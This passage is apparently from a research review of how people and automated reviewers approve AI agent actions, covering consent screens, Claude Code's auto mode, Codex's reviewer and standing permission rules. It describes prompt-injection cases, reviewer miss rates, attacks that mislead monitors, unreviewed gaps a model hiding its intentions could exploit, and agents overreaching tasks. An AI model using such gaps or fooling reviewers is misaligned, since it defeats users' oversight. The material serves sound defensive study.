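On 12-step workflows, reviewers using the ledger approved 13 of 60 harmful requests, compared with 20 of 60 for those using the log. On cumulative violations, ledger users approved 22 of 80 and log users 29. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. That is close to the ledger users' overall rate, so these cases weren't unusually hard for them, but the consequence statement gave them no advantage over the log. The researchers suspect that one statement is too compressed for a chain of several files and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The groups of cases are small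 and overlap, so this is only a hint about where the screen fails.

### What the better screen costs

With the best of the four screens, reviewers still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They also took twice as long as with the plainest screen and refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 10. Whether the better screen is worth the extra time and refusals depends on how many requests there are and how many are harmful.

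Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and treat the study's rates and median times as typical.

| | Plain prompt | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 83 | 140 |
| Reviewing time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

In this illustration, the ledger prevents about three harmful actions but adds nearly 60 wrongly refused requests and almost five hours of reviewing. That would be worthwhile if each harmful action emptied a bank account, but not if each one created an unwanted file.

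Results in real use would probably be worse, because half the requests in the study were harmful and participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Even with the plain prompt, they refused 45% of the harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single planted command, blocked about 17% early in their sessions. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to suspicion, but the ledger's 24.2% is unlikely to hold for a reviewer who sees one harmful request a month.

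The extra time matters much less when there are few prompts. At the study's median times, the ledger would add about 34 seconds for the bookkeeper, who approves one transfer and one email. For a user who answers 200 prompts a day, it would add 56 minutes. A detailed screen is therefore practical mainly after a contract and bounded reads have removed most prompts.

### How often the monitor is right

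In the study, the researchers assumed that the consequence statements were correct. In ordinary use, the monitor has to work them out, and a violation it misses never appears on the screen. The researchers therefore tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers.

The monitor checked 120 points in scripted workflows where the next action would break the user's restriction, and 120 matching points where it would not. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. It detected a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40).

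The researchers then let the monitor block actions by itself whenever its verdict was "violation" or "unknown". Two agents using small open models each ran 120 tasks with malicious content and 120 without. The share of runs with malicious content that led to unauthorized effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for the agent using Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the one using Qwen3 8B. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and required no extra language model calls.

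To find out which parts of the monitor mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | False alarms, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| No links between files | 48 | 6 |
| No accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |

The last row is a good argument for asking users what they want to forbid. Without the user's restriction, the monitor could warn only about actions that looked sensitive in general, so it found fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alarms.

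The monitor also depends on complete records. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations with complete records, but 51 when the researchers withheld part of the record. With those partial records, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%. Real agents use many tools that don't report everything they do, so the result with partial records may be closer to ordinary use. Attacks adapted to the monitor, but fixed in advance, reduced detection to 60 of 80. An attacker who could keep adjusting might do better.

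The gate stopped a larger share of harm than the reviewers did, although it faced different cases. The researchers suggest letting the gate decide the cases that the records can settle and sending the unknown cases to a person, with a description of the missing evidence. The reviewer would then see fewer prompts, each with a specific question. The monitor would still miss some cases. If an incomplete statement makes a harmful action look safe, the reviewer may trust that statement more than a plain prompt. The study did not test whether people notice a wrong statement.

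### Leaks that one run cannot reveal

Some harm leaves no evidence in the record of a single task. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when a user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and a different slot when it is a confidential interview. Each offer contains only permitted information, but someone who knows the pattern could infer the interview from the slot.

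Let *D*(*t*) be everything the assistant may take into account in run *t*, such as the request and the free times, and let *O*(*t*) be what it discloses. The assistant respects its purpose only if, for any two runs *t* and *t*′,

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*t*′) ⇒ *O*(*t*) = *O*(*t*′).

A single run can't violate this condition, because there is nothing to compare it with. Pandey and colleagues use this to prove that a monitor will catch none of these violations if it sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The proof also covers monitors that track ancestry, since no private text reaches the message.

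Nine language models also judged each step of such a leak. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times, about as often as it blocked harmless steps. When the same models were given two runs side by side, eight identified the problem in all 30 trials and the other in 17. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never leaked this way in a separate test of 80 trials, so the leak may be uncommon in practice.

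An approval screen for one offer can't reveal this leak, however well it presents the facts. Preventing the leak is more promising. If the harness uses a bounded read that gives the assistant only the free times and leaves out the reasons, the choice of slot can't depend on the interview.

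## What people notice and why they approve

When a safeguard depends on a person's answer, that person must be equipped to supervise the agent. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four requirements: enough knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and time to step in before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. The bookkeeper has control and time, because the transfer can't proceed without their answer. But they may not know that an agent can pick up an account number from a tampered document, and they will see the number only if the screen shows it and they look. Data & Society warns that users who lack the means to supervise an agent risk becoming "liability sponges."

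Even a well-equipped bookkeeper can approve the thief's transfer. To refuse it, they have to read the request, understand what it would do, check it instead of taking the agent's word, and be willing to leave the invoice unpaid for now. Let *r*, *u*, *v* and *w* be the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones happened. The chance of catching a harmful request is then

*d* = *r* · *u* · *v* · *w*.

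If the bookkeeper has an 80% chance of success at each of four steps, one of which is reading the request, the bookkeeper catches 41% of harmful requests. Perfect reading would raise that only to 51%. A fix that works well on one step can therefore look disappointing in a test that counts only final decisions.

| Cause of the bad approval | What happens with the tampered invoice | A change that would not help |
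|---|---|---|
| Not reading | The bookkeeper clicks "approve" without seeing the account number | More text on the screen |
| Not understanding | They see the number but don't realize it isn't the supplier's | A larger "approve" button, or a longer number |
| Trusting the agent | They see that the account is new and accept the agent's explanation | A clearer explanation from the agent |
| Wanting the action | They have doubts, but the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries | Another warning |

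### Not reading

*Let the Agent Do It?* studied how people handle permission requests in their own work. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, and used the answers to build a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The survey ended early for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

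Among those 107, *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Many looked for particular cues, with 31.8% checking the file named in the request and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. For such readers, the warning that an account is not a saved payee belongs in the title.

Of the people asked, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Both habits are sensible, but checking unexpected requests more closely is unlikely to catch the tampered invoice, because the bookkeeper has just asked for a payment of EUR 1,840 to a supplier and the request is for that amount.

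Familiarity made some people less careful. A third of respondents (33.6%) reported this change over time, which agrees with older field evidence on consent dialogs. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

People often granted lasting permission out of the same impatience. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Some gave agents blanket approval but kept certain tools, commands or credentials off limits, while 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket approval. The researchers conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants future requests approved automatically.

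Respondents were more willing to grant access that was read-only (98.1%), confined to an isolated environment (82.2%) or clearly bounded (81.3%). Contracts, sandboxes and bounded reads provide these limits. But 58.9% said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information, which would rule out the bookkeeper's agent. They might answer differently if they had invoices to pay, since refusing in a survey doesn't mean giving up an agent's help.

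A person can also watch closely and still miss something. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that click and type in ordinary graphical interfaces. Their test screens contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into a choice, such as a pre-ticked consent box. They compared agents alone, people alone, and people supervising an agent whose actions they could stop or override.

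Tang and colleagues found that supervision helped avoid more of the manipulative designs, though not all of them, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. People working alone tended to fail through mental shortcuts and habit, whereas agents failed by continuing the task, sometimes after recognizing the manipulation. Following the agent takes up some of the attention that judgment needs, so a supervised agent doesn't get the full benefit of a person's judgment.

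The bookkeeper might watch the agent type the amount and payee into the bank's payment form but overlook a pre-ticked box that repeats the payment every month. An effect descriptor would list that setting beside the amount, so the bookkeeper wouldn't have to spot it on the bank's page.

If people don't read approval requests, the remedy is to send fewer and put the important fact first. Adding the agent's reasoning probably wouldn't help much, since 42.1% of the survey respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

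### Not understanding

In the practitioner survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. It's easier to tick "full understanding" than to explain it to an interviewer, but the gap doesn't measure overconfidence because the two groups differed. People mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how the agent decided when to ask, or where their data went.

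Several interviewees had misunderstood how much a permission allowed. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another gave full permission and found extra files and an edited README. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that in both cases the agent had not necessarily exceeded its permission. The users had a specific task in mind, but the software enforced permissions by folder.

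Refusals also caused confusion. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers therefore recommend separate answers for "don't take this action" and "don't pursue this approach." They also suggest showing whether an action can be undone, since practitioners weighed that heavily.

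Verbose records can make important details hard to find. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and made an estimate. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer.

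The second study tried three shorter displays with 12 people, eight of them from the first study. One display was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another linked each statement to its evidence, and the third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked evidence and 65% with the requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so some of this difference may be due to easier questions. Participants also took longest with the requirements display, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the others.

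Listing assumptions still seems worthwhile, because an assumption is often what a user would object to. People who misunderstand a request need its consequence explained in their own terms, and showing them fewer prompts would not do that by itself.

### Trusting the agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice that a compromised agent is deceiving them. The researchers recruited 303 paid participants through the research website Prolific. Each completed three of nine simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, handling email or planning a trip. The researchers had secretly tampered with the information, memory or tools behind each agent, so that it gave skewed advice or mishandled private information. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure"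 as noticing.

The researchers assigned each person one of three warnings. Participants who got a single warning at the start noticed 8.6% of the deceptions. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with a dialog that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious. The overall rate was 14.1%. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack, though this figure seems to be for the group warned only at the start.

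The dialog stopped people at the suspicious moment and made them acknowledge it, yet in about three-quarters of cases they later reported nothing unusual. The dialog also depends on software recognizing suspicious output, which a real detector would sometimes fail to do.

The exact rates need some caution because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place, but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. One of its tables also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, a higher figure that may include everyone who noticed at least one of their three deceptions. Most people missed most deceptions on either count, but how much each warning helped is uncertain.

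Interruptions helped more when checking was easy. In a web-search task, the noticing rate rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the dialog. In the travel task, where participants would have had to compare prices and itineraries, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Ease of checking is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the numbers are small. If the dialog group had 60 people, about 20 did each task, and 15% would be about three people.

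Technical expertise didn't appear to help participants notice deceptions. Those with advanced IT or coding experience noticed 6.8% of deceptions with the opening notice, compared with 9.6% for the others, and also noticed slightly fewer with the other two warnings. Li, Dai and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of the output while taking the process for granted. Gaps of three or four points between small groups are weak evidence of a paradox, so it is safer to conclude only that a company can't rely on its technical staff to notice deceptions.

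Participants who reported little trust in the agent's correctness during a task noticed 23.2% of deceptions, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Seeing something odd would also reduce trust, so this doesn't show that distrust makes people more observant. Trust measured beforehand is better evidence, but the results were mixed. Those who noticed a deception had started with slightly lower average trust (3.68 compared with 3.96 on a five-point scale), but groups with high and low initial trust noticed deceptions at almost the same rate.

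People who missed a deception often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the dialog. A safety notice can make people think someone else is doing the checking. One participant said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety."

Showing people more evidence had a similar effect in the third study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve new participants each judged eight completed answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they used a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary record. For the other four, they also had a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions, and links to highlighted evidence.

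| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. Accuracy rose only slightly. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by more than a point, but the size of that rise is also uncertain because there were only 11 such judgments per display.

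The checklist is a likely reason, because a check mark can make a plausible process look like a verified result. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers had often explained that the agent's process looked "reasonable."

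Here people need evidence that the agent did not produce and that they can check with little effort. The bookkeeper's screen could show the proposed account beside the account saved for the supplier, both taken from the bank's records. Comparing the two numbers takes seconds, whereas a link to the invoice would only show the thief's version again.

Li, Dai and colleagues also recommend practice with simulated attacks. Over 90% of the participants who noticed a deception after seeing the reminder or the dialog said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't follow anyone to see whether that intention lasted.

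### Wanting the action

Sometimes people approve despite having doubts. None of these studies set out to measure this, so the evidence is mostly remarks. In the aquarium task, one participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point," but decided to trust it. In another task, a participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought that was probably good enough. Li, Dai and colleagues describe users who set aside security concerns because the agent was so useful, and a practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

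Not all of these approvals are mistakes. A missing recipe does little harm, and a user may reasonably accept a small risk to save an hour. An experiment that scores every such approval as an error confuses inattention with different priorities. Yan's 113-person study of standing rules has the same problem, because people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

Better information won't stop someone who already knows the facts and approves anyway. It may help to set the limit earlier, before a deadline or an angry supplier makes approval attractive. For large payments, a company can require a second approver who gains nothing from paying quickly. The screen can also offer alternatives to yes or no, as four participants in the first Magentic-UI study requested. Options such as "Pay the saved account instead" or "hold this until I have called the supplier" would let the bookkeeper refuse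 the thief's transfer without abandoning the invoice.

### How far the tests resemble real use

Participants in these experiments did not risk their own money, which could bias the results in either direction. They may have been careless because a wrong answer had no consequences, or unusually careful because they had no other work to finish and knew that researchers would examine their answers.

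The samples are also narrow. The Magentic-UI participants all worked for one large technology company, and practitioners who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about them than their colleagues do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, reports similar limits. Twelve of its 17 participants worked at the same company, and most worked at firms that could afford generous use of AI. Their tasks were small enough to review afterwards. A programmer can often discard a bad edit later, but the bookkeeper may be unable to recover a payment.

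Participants spent about 20 minutes on the four-screen experiment, 40 on the deception study and an hour on each Magentic-UI study, so none of these sessions can show what happens to attention after six months of similar prompts. The practitioner study covers longer experience, but it relies on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Participants in the trace-display and four-screen experiments also knew their job was to judge an agent's work. Several people in the third Magentic-UI study said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. Li, Dai and colleagues instead told participants to concentrate on their tasks and asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, so the low noticing rates in that study are more relevant to ordinary work. But those participants weren't asked to approve a specific action, and a prompt would at least have given them a reason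 to pause. Every task also contained a deception, so the study doesn't show how often people would have found an honest agent suspicious.

Bad cases were far too common to be realistic in the deception and trace-display studies, as in the four-screen experiment, and this may have made participants more alert than usual. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* acknowledges that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

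Rarity also makes warnings less believable. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the chance that an alert appears for a harmful request, and *a* the chance that it appears for a harmless one. When an alert appears, the chance that the request is really harmful is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose an alert appears for 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. In an experiment where half the requests are harmful, about 95% of alerts are correct. In an office where only one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of alerts are correct. The software has the same error rates in both settings, but the office worker soon learns that nearly all alerts are false alarms.

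A company could get a better estimate by adding fake harmful requests to its employees' ordinary work, as some already do with phishing emails. For example, it could occasionally ask employees to approve a transfer to an unknown account, record who approved it, and never send the transfer to the bank. Employees would have to know that these tests happen, and the fakes would have to be rare enough not to change how people behave. At one fake a month per person, a department of 100 people would produce 1,200 observations a year.

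## Replacing prompts with standing rules and automated reviewers

Users who want fewer prompts without letting an agent act unchecked have two main options. They can set standing rules that decide whole classes of actions in advance, or they can have an automated reviewer, a second model, judge each action for them. Coding agents now combine the two. Rules apply exactly as written, including any mistakes, while a reviewer can take the circumstances into account but may misjudge them.

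### Rules that decide in advance

A standing rule usually has one of three values. "Allow" runs every matching action, "never" blocks them all, and "ask" sends each one to the user. Unlike a task contract, a rule stays in force from one task to the next, so the user sets it without knowing which payments or files it will cover.

Suppose the bookkeeper sets one rule for spending money. "Allow" would let the agent pay the thief, "never" would leave the supplier unpaid, and "ask" would produce the same prompt as before. None of these separates the right transfer from the wrong one, because the rule doesn't mention the account. A rule that allowed transfers to saved accounts and required approval for all others would separate them.

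Programmers often write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. Allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing every shell command, because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent gives it.

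OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

A rule can also cover less than its author expects. In Claude Code, a rule to ask before "git push", which publishes code to a shared server, matches commands that begin with those two words, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't apply to a push with an option between them. Having a model write the rules doesn't reliably solve this. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules included only 71% of the necessary constraints.

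### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks, with some exceptions at each step:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules settle any action they match.
2. Reads, and file edits inside the project folder, run without review.
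3. A separate model, called the classifier, reviews everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

Because the user's rules apply first, a careless "allow" rule could bypass the reviewer. Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest rules, such as those allowing any shell command or any Python command, while auto mode is on. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can let through a destructive argument the rule's author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which adds some delay.

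By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install software the project already lists and to publish code to the project's own repository. It trusts the project folder and the repositories linked to it at the start, and treats everything else as external until the user or an administrator adds it to a list.

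The reviewer normally sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones. Claude Code removes tool results from this input, so text on a malicious web page can't reach the reviewer directly. Wang and colleagues object to model reviewers in general because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Removing the results weakens this objection, although injected text can still influence the calls the reviewer sees.

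This also leaves the reviewer with less information. If the bookkeeper's agent worked this way, the reviewer would receive the request to pay the supplier and a transfer to some account, but not the list of saved payees the agent had looked up. It would therefore have nothing to compare the account with. A developer could fix this with a small program that passes the saved account number to the reviewer as trusted information.

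The reviewer also enforces restrictions stated in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the message from the transcript each time, so the restriction is lost if compaction removes the message, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a restriction has to hold.

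The user can also clear many blocks with a message, but the message must name the action and what makes it dangerous. To allow a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work, the user has to name the branch. "You can force-push" is too vague. Like an exact-effect approval, the permission normally covers one action. But a model has to judge whether the action matches the user's words, while an exact-effect approval relies on a digest, which requires no judgment.

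If the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code again prompts the user for approval. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, distinguishes between what Codex can do, when it must ask for approval and who answers. The sandbox controls what Codex can do. By default, commands on the user's computer can write only in the project folder and temporary directories and have no network access.

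OpenAI describes three common approval policies that determine when Codex must ask for permission. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask, though the sandbox can still restrict it. Another setting sends requests to either the user (the default) or a separate reviewing agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, switching to the reviewing agent changes who answers the requests but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

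The reviewing agent looks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It can let low- and medium-risk actions run if the policy permits them. High-risk actions need enough authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy forbids critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports. Much of the convenience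 comes from the sandbox, which made 93% of the actions safe enough to run without review.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would approve. It is little evidence of safety, because users who approve by reflex will have approved some harmful requests, and a reviewer that agrees with them will approve those requests too.

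Both products leave many actions unreviewed. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't check ordinary edits in the project folder, and Codex's doesn't check anything that stays inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm through these actions, or write a harmful request that looks innocent. In tests, they found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect reviewers of this kind to ever provide firm guarantees.

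### What the reviewers miss

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both figures as results from production traffic, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) traces the 17% to a curated set of 52 overeager actions. If the 17% did come from that set, the reviewer missed about nine actions, and its true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

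Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for maintaining software systems to test the reviewer. Each request had a clear goal but didn't specify exactly what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. They compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with reference answers. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%).

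Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. Edits to project files, which run without review, made up 36.8% of all actions. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the files where that tool kept its records. On cleanup tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate reached 92.9%. But reviewing every file edit would not have been enough, because the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did see and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

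Later tests by the two companies used more clear-cut cases and produced much lower miss rates.

| Test | Reviewer | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, reported at launch | Claude Code | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | Claude Code | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the reviewer saw | Claude Code | 70.3% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Claude Code | 11% |
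| Synthetic attacks, before and after fixes | Claude Code | 12%, then 7% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% |

The last figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the additional misses minor.

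None of these rates describes ordinary work, and the tests differ too much to rank the two products. Together, the results suggest that reviewers are good at spotting commands that look dangerous but poor at judging what an incomplete request authorizes. A stronger reviewer might guess better in ambiguous cases, but sometimes the user hasn't said enough to determine what is allowed.

The clearly dangerous commands came from Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, who became less careful as they saw more prompts. Over the whole test, the testers blocked 13.6% of the planted commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0% of them. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and missed only six that a tester stopped, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. These testers weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is so large that auto mode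 would probably still have done better if they had been.

The fall from 12% to 7% came from work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

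Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, a model classified 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users had chosen the modes themselves and may have used them for different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

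Trajectory Labs, an outside firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models without permission checks, so the models were resisting nearly all the attacks on their own. A reviewer's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded under Codex's automated review. OpenAI has since changed that reviewer.

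### One day with three permission systems

Yan compared approval of every action, an automated reviewer and users' own standing rules in one experiment. Participants were recruited through a commercial testing service on August 4 and 5, 2026. They lived in the United States, didn't work in the software industry and received $10 for about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 people remained.

Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the person had been given. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying a $12 insurance policy and a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions and private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

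One group answered a prompt for every action. For the second group, a model had already decided which actions could run and which required asking the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

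| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 97 of 245 overreach actions. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that the share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with the rules than with approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval of every action remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

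The time saved was also uncertain. People with rules spent an estimated 12.9 seconds less than those who approved every action, but the interval ran from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. Setting the four rules took about 31 of their 128.8 seconds. They would do that only once, so the saving should grow over time.

Participants reported a similarly high degree of control with all three systems, and those whose rules let through the most overreach felt no less in control than the others. A company that judged its permission settings by user satisfaction would therefore miss the difference in protection.

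### Why the rules gave so little protection

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to the user as prompts.

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Blocked | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, users had approved 133 at a prompt. People with rules approved 66.8% of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. At the lower rate, about 80 of those 199 actions would have run instead of 133. The rules would then have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than asking about every action did, so the whole gap comes from how people answered the prompts.

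Yan's data don't show why those answers differed. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts were probably more permissive. But this can't account for the overall result, since the 97 blocked actions include everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, or assume that an action is reasonable if their own rule triggered the prompt.

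Participants' earlier judgments help explain why they chose "ask". Before the task, each participant had judged two examples from each category, such as a necessary fee and an optional purchase they hadn't requested. In 66 of 140 cases, they gave the two examples different answers, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. One rule couldn't express both answers, since the spending category, for instance, covered both the ride they wanted and the lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

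Broad categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "allow" or "never" to both examples, but only 11 of those led to the matching rule. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking anything the task required. Twenty-three of the 35 participants still chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. Participants didn't know in advance, though, that every request for private information would be unnecessary.

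Firm rules also had drawbacks. Outside the private-information category, "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. Yan's counts imply that five people allowed all deletions, so the assistant permanently deleted the timesheet without asking them.

### How far the result can be trusted

In this study, "overreach" means an action outside the assigned task, whether or not the user would regret it. The call to the airport is the most doubtful case, because most people in every group approved it.

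| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Buy travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
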